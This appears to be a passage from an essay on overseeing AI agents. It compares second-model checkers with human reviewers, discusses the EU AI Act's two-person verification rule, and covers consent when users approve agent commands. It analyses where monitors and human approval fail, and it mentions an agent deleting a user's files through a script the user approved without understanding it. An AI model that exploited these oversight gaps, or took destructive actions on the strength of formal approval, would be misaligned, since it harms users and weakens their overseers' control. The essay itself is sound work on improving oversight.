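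Choosing a model from another company did not help in this test, since errors were about as correlated between companies as among three Google models. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small, weaker ones (a correlation of 0.07). But a mixed group of 11 models was right slightly less often by majority vote than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%), so a different checker is useful only if it is also accurate enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a different kind of AI judge made errors in the same places as language models, so using one after the other gained little.

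Two models can miss the same errors, so their miss rates shouldn't be multiplied, but this doesn't show that a person would do better than a second model. A second model that corrects 40% of the first one's errors compares well with Anthropic's testers, who caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, though the tasks were so different that the comparison is only suggestive. A company can find out which works better for its own agents by planting the same errors for a person and a second model and counting the extra errors each catches.

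### The European Union's two-person rule

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems require a second person for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera against a database. Under Article 14(5), as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under European or national law.

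The rule will apply from 2 December 2027, under an amending regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The word "separately" makes this rule stricter than many hospital policies, which require two signatures but not two independent checks. The Act's introductory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. Both people may therefore see the same blurred image and know that the software has already reported a match, so they can easily make the same mistake. Two people who each accept 30% of false matches would both accept 9% of them if their errors were independent, but about 20% under the nuclear handbook's formula for high dependence.

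Article 14(5) specifies how many people must verify a match but sets no detection rate. The Act also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, although teaching people about it had mixed results in the flight simulator. An organisation could comply with the rule and still not know how many false matches its staff accept. It could find out by planting false matches among the real ones.

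### Consent and accountability

There is a strong case that human approval serves consent and accountability as well as error detection, because only the user knows what she wanted. The same command to delete a folder may be what one user asked for and a disaster for another. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its classifier were mistakes about what the user had agreed to, which a more accurate detector of dangerous commands would not necessarily fix.

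For the purpose of consent, it is encouraging that Claude Code's users reject so many plans. Some of them may just prefer another approach, but asking for consent is meant to let them express that preference. This is also a reason to ask users about goals, limits and irreversible steps rather than about every command.

Consent requires understanding what one is agreeing to. A user who approves a script without being able to see what it does has authorised it only formally. If the script deletes her files, the record of her approval may shift the blame to her, even though she had no practical way to prevent the loss.

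Accountability can also improve detection, as the prospect of individual feedback did in the Berlin monitoring experiments. Reviewers can't expect feedback from a log of approvals that nobody examines. An employer who wants both benefits would have to record reviewers' names and also tell them how well they did.

An organisation may have good reason to keep human approval even if its reviewers catch few errors, but it should not count that approval as protection against the errors they miss. This matters most when other people bear the risk, such as customers whose data an agent handles, because the agent's user can't consent on their behalf.
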